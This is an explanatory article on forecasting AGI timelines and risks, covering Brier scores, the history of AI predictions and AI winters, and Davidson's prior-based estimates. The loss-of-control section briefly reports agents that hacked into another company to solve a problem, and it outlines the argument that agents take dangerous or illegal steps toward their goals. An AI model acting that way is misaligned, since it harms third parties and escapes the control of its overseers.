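# How far analogies and past predictions can be trusted in forecasting AGI and its risks

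## Terms and how a forecast is judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Researchers have predicted its arrival since the field began in the 1950s, and some have long warned that it could be dangerous. When AGI will come and how much harm it might do are in practice one question, and current answers differ widely. The latest State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on a standing panel answered 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning the AI company Anthropic's systems with human values, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% (L.A. Times, 2026, *Is there really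 a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*). The safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

### Four ways to answer

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that forecasters have no established method for producing such numbers and have to combine several noisy ones. Most of the methods the paper lists rely on a record, an analogy, a trend or a structural argument.

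One way to judge a forecast is to check how earlier forecasts did. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (generalists with unusually accurate results in scored tournaments), AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. That is a reason to move today's predicted dates earlier, but a record that starts in the 1950s, when people predicted much faster progress than they got, is a reason to move them later.

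A forecast by analogy assumes that AI will follow the course of an earlier technology, very often electricity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites work showing that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after electric power was first adopted. If AI follows the same course, the upheaval could still be a long way off when the technology is ready.

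A forecaster can also extend a curve. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Sarma and colleagues estimate that this horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a four-hour horizon would reach 64 hours after four doublings, or about 28 months. The hard part is deciding which stretch of the curve to extend. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older pace. Todd often forecast something halfway between the two, and those forecasts were too low.

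A structural argument derives an outcome from the incentives, goals or mechanisms of a situation, without counting past cases. The case for worrying about loss of control has this form. People give an AI agent a goal, and a capable agent may take dangerous or illegal steps to reach it. As companies and governments hand over more decisions to AI, an irreversible step becomes more likely. People made this argument long before there were any incidents to cite, though incidents can support it. The L.A. Times, for example, cites some 700 agents inside OpenAI that hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem.

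In practice the four overlap. For example, a researcher who answers "2040" in a survey has presumably combined a partly remembered trend, an analogy or two, and some view of how agents behave.

### What the words mean

Some definitions of AGI are much more demanding than others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores systems from 0 to 100% using the kinds of test that psychologists give to people; GPT-4, from 2023, got 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a stricter definition, under which AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.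 That stricter definition probably explains some of the gap between 2050 and the earlier dates.

The State of AI Report does not define AGI in its forecast for 2027, and Lee asks what anyone will score the forecast against a year from now. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the usual definitions of AGI and argues that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, 22% said AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). To avoid such disputes, the Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as existing once more than half of the panel agrees that it does.

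In the largest surveys, AI researchers forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. Grace and colleagues define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Because "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing, HLMI is a more demanding standard than AGI. But it requires only that such machines be feasible, not that employers have adopted them. Sarma and colleagues separate three dates that forecasters often treat as one: when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it visibly changes the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

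An existential catastrophe is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the wording of the usual survey question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces. An answer of 10% to that question therefore includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future. Hubinger's figure is for extinction alone.

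The remaining terms come from the psychology of planning. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a strong tendency to treat every problem as unique. Planners who do this take the inside view. They study the details of the case, imagine how the work will go, and anchor on that scenario. Planners who take the outside view set the details aside and look at how similar cases turned out. These cases are the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome among them is its base rate.

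In McKinsey Quarterly, Daniel Kahneman gives the example of a team writing a school curriculum, whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When Kahneman asked one of them, Seymour Fox, how comparable teams had done, Fox said they had taken seven to ten years and some had never finished. The job took eight years. Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate and then adjusting. For example, someone guessing a woman's height would start with the average for women in her city, then add something on learning that her son plays centre for the school basketball team.

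Some questions have a good reference class. For example, Bent Flyvbjerg's database of large projects shows that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, according to Collins in *The outside view*. AGI has no such database, and people dispute which reference class it belongs in. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* notes that "outside view" can now mean more than forecasting from a reference class, so it is worth checking whether someone who appeals to it has an actual base rate.

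### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated when events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Calibration is valuable, but a well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

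Telling likely events from unlikely ones is a separate skill from calibration, and meteorologists check the two separately. Wilson's *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts* covers calibration, which meteorologists call reliability, in one part and discrimination in another. A forecaster can discriminate well without being calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. Rain came 7% of the time when the forecast chance was below 20%, and 50% of the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts separated wetter days from drier ones but were badly overconfident when they gave rain a high chance.

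Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score that rewards both virtues at once. For a yes-or-no event, take the stated probability *p*, set the outcome *o* to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the gap: (*p* − *o*)². The average over many forecasts is the Brier score. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Brier's original formula adds the gap for "rain" to the gap for "no rain" and so runs up to 2; the figures here are on the 0-to-1 scale.)

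For example, in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave 60%. A quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter 30%, according to Sarma and colleagues.

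| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Confident yes, 81% | 0.19² = 0.036 | 0.81² = 0.656 |
| Cautious yes, 60% | 0.40² = 0.160 | 0.60² = 0.360 |
| Leaning no, 30% | 0.70² = 0.490 | 0.30² = 0.090 |

According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, so the middle column applies. Confident forecasts of yes scored well here but would have scored badly had the answer been no. Todd had given 7% to a similar event by the end of 2027, which scores 0.865. The 81% group may have been lucky, since one question is not enough to show that they knew more than the others.

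Brier wanted a score that would not encourage forecasters to engage in "playing the system", and some algebra shows that the Brier score meets this aim. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability *p* but announces *q*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on *q*, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21. Saying 100% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.30, and hedging at 50% raises it to 0.25.

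Brier also worked through ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Forecasting 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.21, so the actual forecasts' lower, better score had to come from telling the wet occasions from the dry ones.

### Risks that can happen only once

Judging forecasts this way takes many resolved questions, and rare events are hard to judge even with many trials. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening on each independent trial. The probability of 20 trials without an accident is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If the chance is 10% per trial, the probability is 0.90²⁰, or about 0.12. Twenty trials without an accident are therefore decent evidence against the 10% figure, since that result is nearly seven times as probable at 1%. They do very little to separate 1% from 0.1%, where the probability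 is 0.98. At 1% per trial, it takes about 300 trials for the chance of at least one accident to reach 95%.

Forecasts of existential catastrophe cannot be scored over such a series, because the catastrophe can happen only once, and after an extinction nobody would be left to work out the scores. Until it happens, scoring favours whoever gave the lowest probability. If the true chance over some decade is 10%, and one forecaster says 10% and another 1%, there is a 90% chance that the decade passes safely. In that case the first forecaster scores 0.01 and the second 0.0001, so the second gets the better score despite being wrong by a factor of ten.

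People's answers also do not agree closely enough to substitute for a score. The median answer among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median between 40 and 60% among the audience of a public event at Harvard, who answered a slightly altered version of the question. The audience was self-selected, which probably accounts for much of the gap, but there is no outcome that could show which group is better calibrated. Such figures are expert judgements about an unprecedented risk rather than measured frequencies, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) cautions about the latest survey. Whether they should guide policy anyway is a separate dispute.

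The arrival of AGI is also a one-off event, though people would presumably be around afterwards to check the forecasts. Until then, we can only score forecasters on questions that resolve sooner. Sarma and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over, because a person can be well calibrated on whether an AI will score above 90% on some test by a fixed date but poorly calibrated on when machines will match human intelligence in general.

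### A person, a method or a claim

A record on nearer-term questions can establish different things depending on whether it is meant to test a person, a method or a claim. A person's record seems to show skill only in the field it covers. Superforecasters have the best results on geopolitical events, but in Todd's comparison they underestimated AI progress more than the AI experts did.

A forecasting method has to be judged on many cases. Fox's outside view of the curriculum project turned out almost exactly right, but Kahneman, in McKinsey Quarterly, calls this surely a fluke that should not count as evidence for the outside view. He says a well-chosen reference class gives a rough estimate. Flyvbjerg's database supports the outside view much better than the curriculum story does, because it covers many projects.

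Claims are the hardest to test this way. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as those who expected it later, who had a slight edge that was not statistically significant. Two people can expect the same benchmark gains over the next year and still disagree about what those gains will lead to. A forecasting record helps test a claim only if believers and doubters would have predicted different things, and the questions about 2025 apparently did not divide people who disagree about the date of AGI.

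## AGI predictions from 1956 to 2012 and the AI winters

Predictions of AGI itself form the longest record in the field. People often argue that AI researchers have promised too much since the 1950s, so current forecasts are probably too early as well. Muehlhauser (2016) checked this for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, by finding many of the original predictions and reading them in context. Some of the famous ones were more modest than people remember, and one may have been made up.

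### What the founders predicted

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues suggested that ten people spend two months of 1956 working on machines that could use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in that time. Their forecast was optimistic, but they gave no date for human-level AI. According to Muehlhauser, McCarthy recalled half a century later that the workshop had disappointed mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

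Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years, which Herbert Simon read out at a banquet of operations researchers in November 1957. They predicted that a computer would be "the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it, would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. Simon expected machines as versatile as people in "a visible future", but gave no date.

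The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) suggests that people with the most imagination and expertise may be so excited by advances that they understate the difficulties.

Simon's best-known prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but it comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon predicts in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Langlois thinks the essay's predictions hold up remarkably well (*Cognitive Comparative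 Advantage and the Organization of Work*, 2002).

This defence is only partial. Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do, and his caveat about jobs does not soften that claim. Comparative advantage is about who is relatively better at a task, so people could keep their jobs even if machines were better at everything. Similarly, a manager who is also the best typist in the office may still do well to leave the typing to someone else.

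The mathematician I. J. Good made several different predictions between 1959 and 1970. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. (organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces both passages.) By 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years. His expected wait had therefore grown from 16 years in 1962 to 24 in 1970.

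Good at least attached a rough probability to the 1965 forecast, so it can be scored. If "more probable than not" meant 55%, the Brier score is 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A forecast of 95% would have scored 0.90.

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match people in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704. By 1967 Minsky was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 30 years, that prediction failed in about 1997.

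The most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky appeared in Life magazine, where Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Other researchers reportedly thought this a little wishful and suggested 15 years. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997.

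There are good reasons to believe the denial. Brad Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach and that many of the quotations were imaginary or taken badly out of context. Minsky later claimed to have expected an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser could not trace that line back further than 1981. The 1967 prediction is better to cite because it appears in Minsky's own book.

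### How common the optimism was

A few quotations from Simon, Good and Minsky cannot show what the whole field believed. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contained no prediction about when human-level AI would arrive. The earliest known survey, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Only about a quarter shared anything like the founders' timetable, but most still expected success by 2022, which was too early by the usual definitions of AGI.

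Some prominent people were sceptical well before the disappointments. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another Dartmouth organiser, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert in computers, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

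Muehlhauser guesses that someone who had studied the field for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to Simon and Minsky, might well have shared their excitement. After more than 40 hours of serious study, the same person would probably have held views closer to those of Shannon and Pierce. Muehlhauser admits that he is guessing with hindsight. If the guess is right, the early failures are stronger evidence against trusting the loudest experts than against trusting experts in general.

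### Dreyfus and the opposite error

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared Simon's predictions with eight years of results. In area after area, he saw "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". The chess program that Simon had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. A researcher whose program proved school geometry theorems had announced that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, which Dreyfus considered the field's clearest failure.

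After arguing from the track record, Dreyfus made a structural argument that digital computers could never overcome some of these difficulties. Someone betting on a horse race, for example, can usually rely on the horse's age, jockey and past results, but now and then it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. People keep such possibilities at the edge of their attention. Dreyfus argued that a computer must either check every one of them and never finish, or leave some out and sometimes miss one that matters.

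Language seemed to pose a similar problem, because the meaning of a word depends on its context and the context depends on the meanings of the words. Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could not master everyday language and would make only limited progress in chess and go. He thought they could not get much further, writing that "the boundary is near".

The track-record argument has held up well. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics but found Dreyfus's criticism of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Later systems have badly weakened the structural argument. Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world chess champion, a program beat one of the world's best go players in 2016, and today's language models handle ambiguous sentences without anyone spelling out the context.

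Dreyfus took from Shannon the idea that such abilities might need a new type of computer, in which no single component does an easily described job. Artificial neural networks fit that description fairly well, but they run on digital hardware. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often used "digital computer" to mean a computer programmed with the methods of the day, and his error is smaller on that reading. Dreyfus still had good evidence only that those methods had stalled, and that was weak evidence about what other methods might do or how soon they would arrive.

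### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

A large collection of predictions should be less biased than a selection of famous quotations. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI that was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wang and Potter searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI.

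Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year to which the predictor assigned a 50% probability. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about somewhat weaker or stronger AI. The process involved some judgement. For example, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded as dates 50 years apart, although the people who wrote them probably meant much the same thing.

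Predictions often differed by 50 years or more. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, a range that included 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts. They had reasons to expect this, since experts do well where they get quick feedback, and nobody gets any on when AI will arrive because it has never been built.

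They also tested the idea that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, but the predictions did not fit this pattern. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not classify people as experts or non-experts. One column recorded how each prediction had been reached, and "expert authority" was one of its eight possible entries. That label was on 62 predictions, the same as the supposed number of experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as describing the person rather than the method, and both accept that the finding was an error.

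AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* lists some of the consequences. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was among the "non-experts", while Darrach, the Life journalist, was among the "experts". Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the predictor's actual field:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
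|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

In these small groups, people who work on AGI make predictions similar to those of futurists, while other AI researchers are much more cautious. The table cannot show which group is more accurate because most of the predicted dates have not arrived yet, but it removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference to people's predictions.

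Armstrong and Sotala also argued that 15 predictions had already failed, and that their distribution looked strikingly similar to that of the rest. Part of that similarity is unavoidable. A prediction made in 1970 could fail by 2012 only if it forecast AGI less than 42 years ahead, so long-range forecasts were unlikely to be in the failed group.

The cluster of predictions putting AI about 20 years away has held up better, and Armstrong still found it in every group except "others". It fits the old joke that AI is always 20 years away, but it need not reflect bias. Someone who thinks a breakthrough is equally likely in any year will give the same waiting time whenever they are asked. Years of failure should presumably lower the estimated chance of success, and Tom Davidson has since tried to calculate by how much.

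### Who gets into the record

AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, also cleaned up the database. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, researchers removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions, leaving 65 in total. All six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. The chance of that happening by luck is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, so the founders' generation probably was unusually optimistic. Otherwise, predictions from before and after 2000 were spread over similar distances into the future.

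Published predictions can lean early even if nobody making them reasons badly. One reason is that a person who thinks AGI is 200 years away is unlikely to spend a career on it, so the people with the most relevant knowledge are also those who were optimistic to begin with. In the same data, the median date among predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this selection effect can move the median earlier by around two decades.

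The other cause is that people who expect AI soon are more likely to speak publicly, since "AI in ten years" makes a better headline than "probably not this century". AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, who answered because they were asked, and found that the survey medians were roughly a decade later. The comparison is rough, since only about half of the surveys gave later dates than expected. AI Impacts estimates that this selection shifts public predictions earlier by less than a decade.

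The collectors' contacts also affected which predictions they found. According to Muehlhauser, 18 of the 65 predictions come from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and another 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website created by the Singularity Institute. A search that started from the machine-learning community might have produced quite different dates.

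Correcting for all this by adding 20 or 30 years to any date an AGI researcher announces could make the forecast less accurate. Selection explains why published dates are earlier than other people's, but the other people may be wrong. The forecasters in Todd's review had already expected too little progress, so adding decades to their dates would have made their forecasts worse.

### The two winters

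The "AI winters" were periods when funding for AI and interest in it fell after a boom. Historians disagree about when the first one began. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that machine translation of general scientific text did not exist and that "none is in immediate prospect", and the US government cancelled funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had severe limits, after which money for neural network research almost disappeared. In 1973 a report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI at all but two universities, and the US defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding around the same time.

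However, the historian and AI researcher Nils Nilsson describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, remembered explosive growth there. A few years later the problems "were looking more difficult", and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to scale to larger problems. The histories that Muehlhauser read do agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be.

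The next boom was in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Japan announced a ten-year project to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with projects of their own. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

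Researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, where Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster. From 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many AI programs collapsed as ordinary workstations caught up, and companies found that expert systems were expensive to maintain. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project ended in the early 1990s without reaching its most ambitious goals.

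The second AI winter was mostly the failure of a product, expert systems. Muehlhauser knows of only three published predictions of anything like human-level machine intelligence between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. All three extrapolated computing power and had little to do with expert systems. A 1984 article in Fortune argued that expert systems had no more claim to intelligence than many conventional programs. The first winter followed real predictions of human-level AI, so it can be cited as a failed promise of AGI, but the second should not be. It is better evidence of how investors behave when a useful technology turns out to be less useful than they had hoped.

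### Does hype follow a curve?

Since 1995 the technology research company Gartner has drawn this sort of history as a "hype cycle". Expectations for a new technology rise steeply to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb more slowly to a plateau of productive use. If technologies reliably followed this curve, a forecaster could locate AI on it and predict what comes next.

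People who have checked the curve against data have found little support for using it that way. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (2010), Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer pointed out that it combines two different things, a burst of enthusiasm and the gradual maturing of a technology. In *The Hype Cycle Model* (2016), Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert looked for the pattern in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies. They thought the idea of hype was worth keeping, but not necessarily the curve. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts and found that, of more than 200 technologies, only a handful had moved through the whole curve roughly as predicted, and over 50 had appeared in a single year and never again.

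AI fits the curve poorly because it had at least two peaks and two troughs, with different methods and products each time. These studies do not support forecasting a slump on the grounds that every technology has one, or assuming that every slump ends in recovery.

### What a bust would show now

A financial bust is nonetheless possible. The Bank of England has warned that borrowing for AI adds to risks in the financial system. Large cloud companies have borrowed heavily through bonds to pay for data centres, and the Bank has pointed to links between AI firms and credit markets through which losses could spread. It has also warned that AI companies' share prices are high and could fall sharply if the profits investors expect do not arrive.

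This is a warning about debts and profits. Investors can lose money on a technology that works, such as when they pay too much for it or competition drives prices down. A crash on its own would show only that revenue had fallen short of what lenders and shareholders expected. AI systems could still be improving, as chess programs were after the crash of the late 1980s, and one of those programs went on to beat Kasparov.

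Training and running large AI systems costs a great deal of money, so a fall in investment would probably slow progress after a delay, as companies postponed data centres and cut back on experiments. The size of the slowdown would depend on how much progress comes from spending and how much from better methods. Forecasts of AGI by 2027 or 2030 that assume continued growth in spending would then need later dates, but the case that AGI is possible would be about as strong as before.

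The clearest sign of a halt in capability would be that systems stopped improving while companies were still spending heavily on them. That would be closer to what happened in the late 1960s, when disappointing results came before the funding cuts. One way to check is to track the time horizon. If it normally doubles every seven months, two years without improvement would leave it at about a tenth of its trend value. A gap that large would be hard to miss, and it would be much better evidence against early dates for AGI than a fall in share prices.

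## Davidson's estimate from decades without AGI

Seventy years of research have not produced AGI, and people often take that as a reason to think it is still far off. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to work out how good a reason it is. Davidson starts by imagining someone who goes into isolation in 1956 and afterwards hears each year only how much research effort and computing power went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. He then asks what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

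A prior is the probability someone assigns before looking at a body of evidence. Davidson calls his priors "semi-informative" because they draw on common sense and the history of other technologies, but not on what AI systems can do.

### Laplace's rule

The method builds on the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for a toy problem. Suppose all you know is that the sun has risen on each of the last *k* days. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). You get the same answer by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days with a sunrise.

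For AGI, each year since the Dartmouth workshop counts as a failed trial. After 64 failures, at the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. Davidson considers these probabilities much too high, because the same rule would have given a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

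Davidson therefore changes the imaginary record. It now contains one success in *N* attempts, so the first trial has a 1/*N* chance of success. After *n* real failures the record shows one success in *N* + *n* attempts, and the chance on the next trial is 1/(*N* + *n*). To find the chance of success within the next *m* trials, first multiply together the chances of failing each one:

(*N*+*n*−1)/(*N*+*n*) × (*N*+*n*)/(*N*+*n*+1) × … × (*N*+*n*+*m*−2)/(*N*+*n*+*m*−1)

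Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (*N*+*n*−1)/(*N*+*n*+*m*−1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success, *m*/(*N*+*n*+*m*−1).

Counting 2026, there have been 70 failed years. If *N* is 300, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%. The result depends heavily on *N*:

| *N* | Chance in the first ten years, as seen in 1956 | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failures |
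|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 11% |
| 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 0.93% |

Seventy failures in a row greatly lower the estimate of someone who started at 1 in 10, because that person had given them only an 11% chance. But someone who started at 1 in 300 had given them an 81% chance and has little to revise. Davidson concludes that a very low estimate for 2036 has to come mainly from a belief, held before anyone had tried to build AGI, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

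Each year without AGI also lengthens the median predicted wait by one year, which moves the median date two years later. The median wait is *N* + *n* − 1 years, so for *N* = 300 it has grown from 299 years in 1956 to 369 now.

The forecaster also chooses how fast to update. If the imaginary record contains *v* successes instead of one, and the first-trial chance is still 1/*N*, the chance on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, uses half a success, so failures lower the estimate faster. For someone who starts at 1 in 100, a century of failure lowers the yearly chance to 1 in 200 with one imaginary success, 1 in 300 with half a success, and only 1 in 110 with ten. Davidson prefers values of *v* between a half and one. At *N* = 300, moving from one to a half lowers the estimate for 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

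### Choosing the starting chance

Davidson looked at four reference classes to choose *N* and considered all the resulting arguments fairly weak. The most relevant class was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Eleven examples took a median of 75 years. Since these are all successes, the list probably makes such projects look easier than they are. An optimistic reading gives AGI a 50% chance within 50 years of effort (*N* = 50), and a conservative one gives it 25% within a century (*N* = 300).

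Davidson used other transformative technologies to estimate an upper limit on the starting chance. If history contains two developments that changed work and society as much as AGI would, and such developments become more likely as technology advances faster, the starting chance should be below 1 in 130. Davidson also checked what the method would imply for other transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020. If there are ten, a high starting chance for each would predict implausibly many breakthroughs per decade, so this check suggests a limit of about 1 in 100.

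The best data came from mathematics. AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year. But proving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI, and Davidson gave this class the least weight. The final range was 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300. Davidson thought a reasonable person could differ from these numbers by a factor of three or more.

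### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of research effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. In a second version of the model, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers have put into AI. If the field grows at a steady percentage rate, there are the same number of trials every year, and if it grows faster, there are more.

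Davidson assumed that the estimate based on years suits a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI was growing by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, so each year of AI research contained as many trials as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 failed years then count as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. With *N* = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/498, or 8%, about double the estimate based on years.

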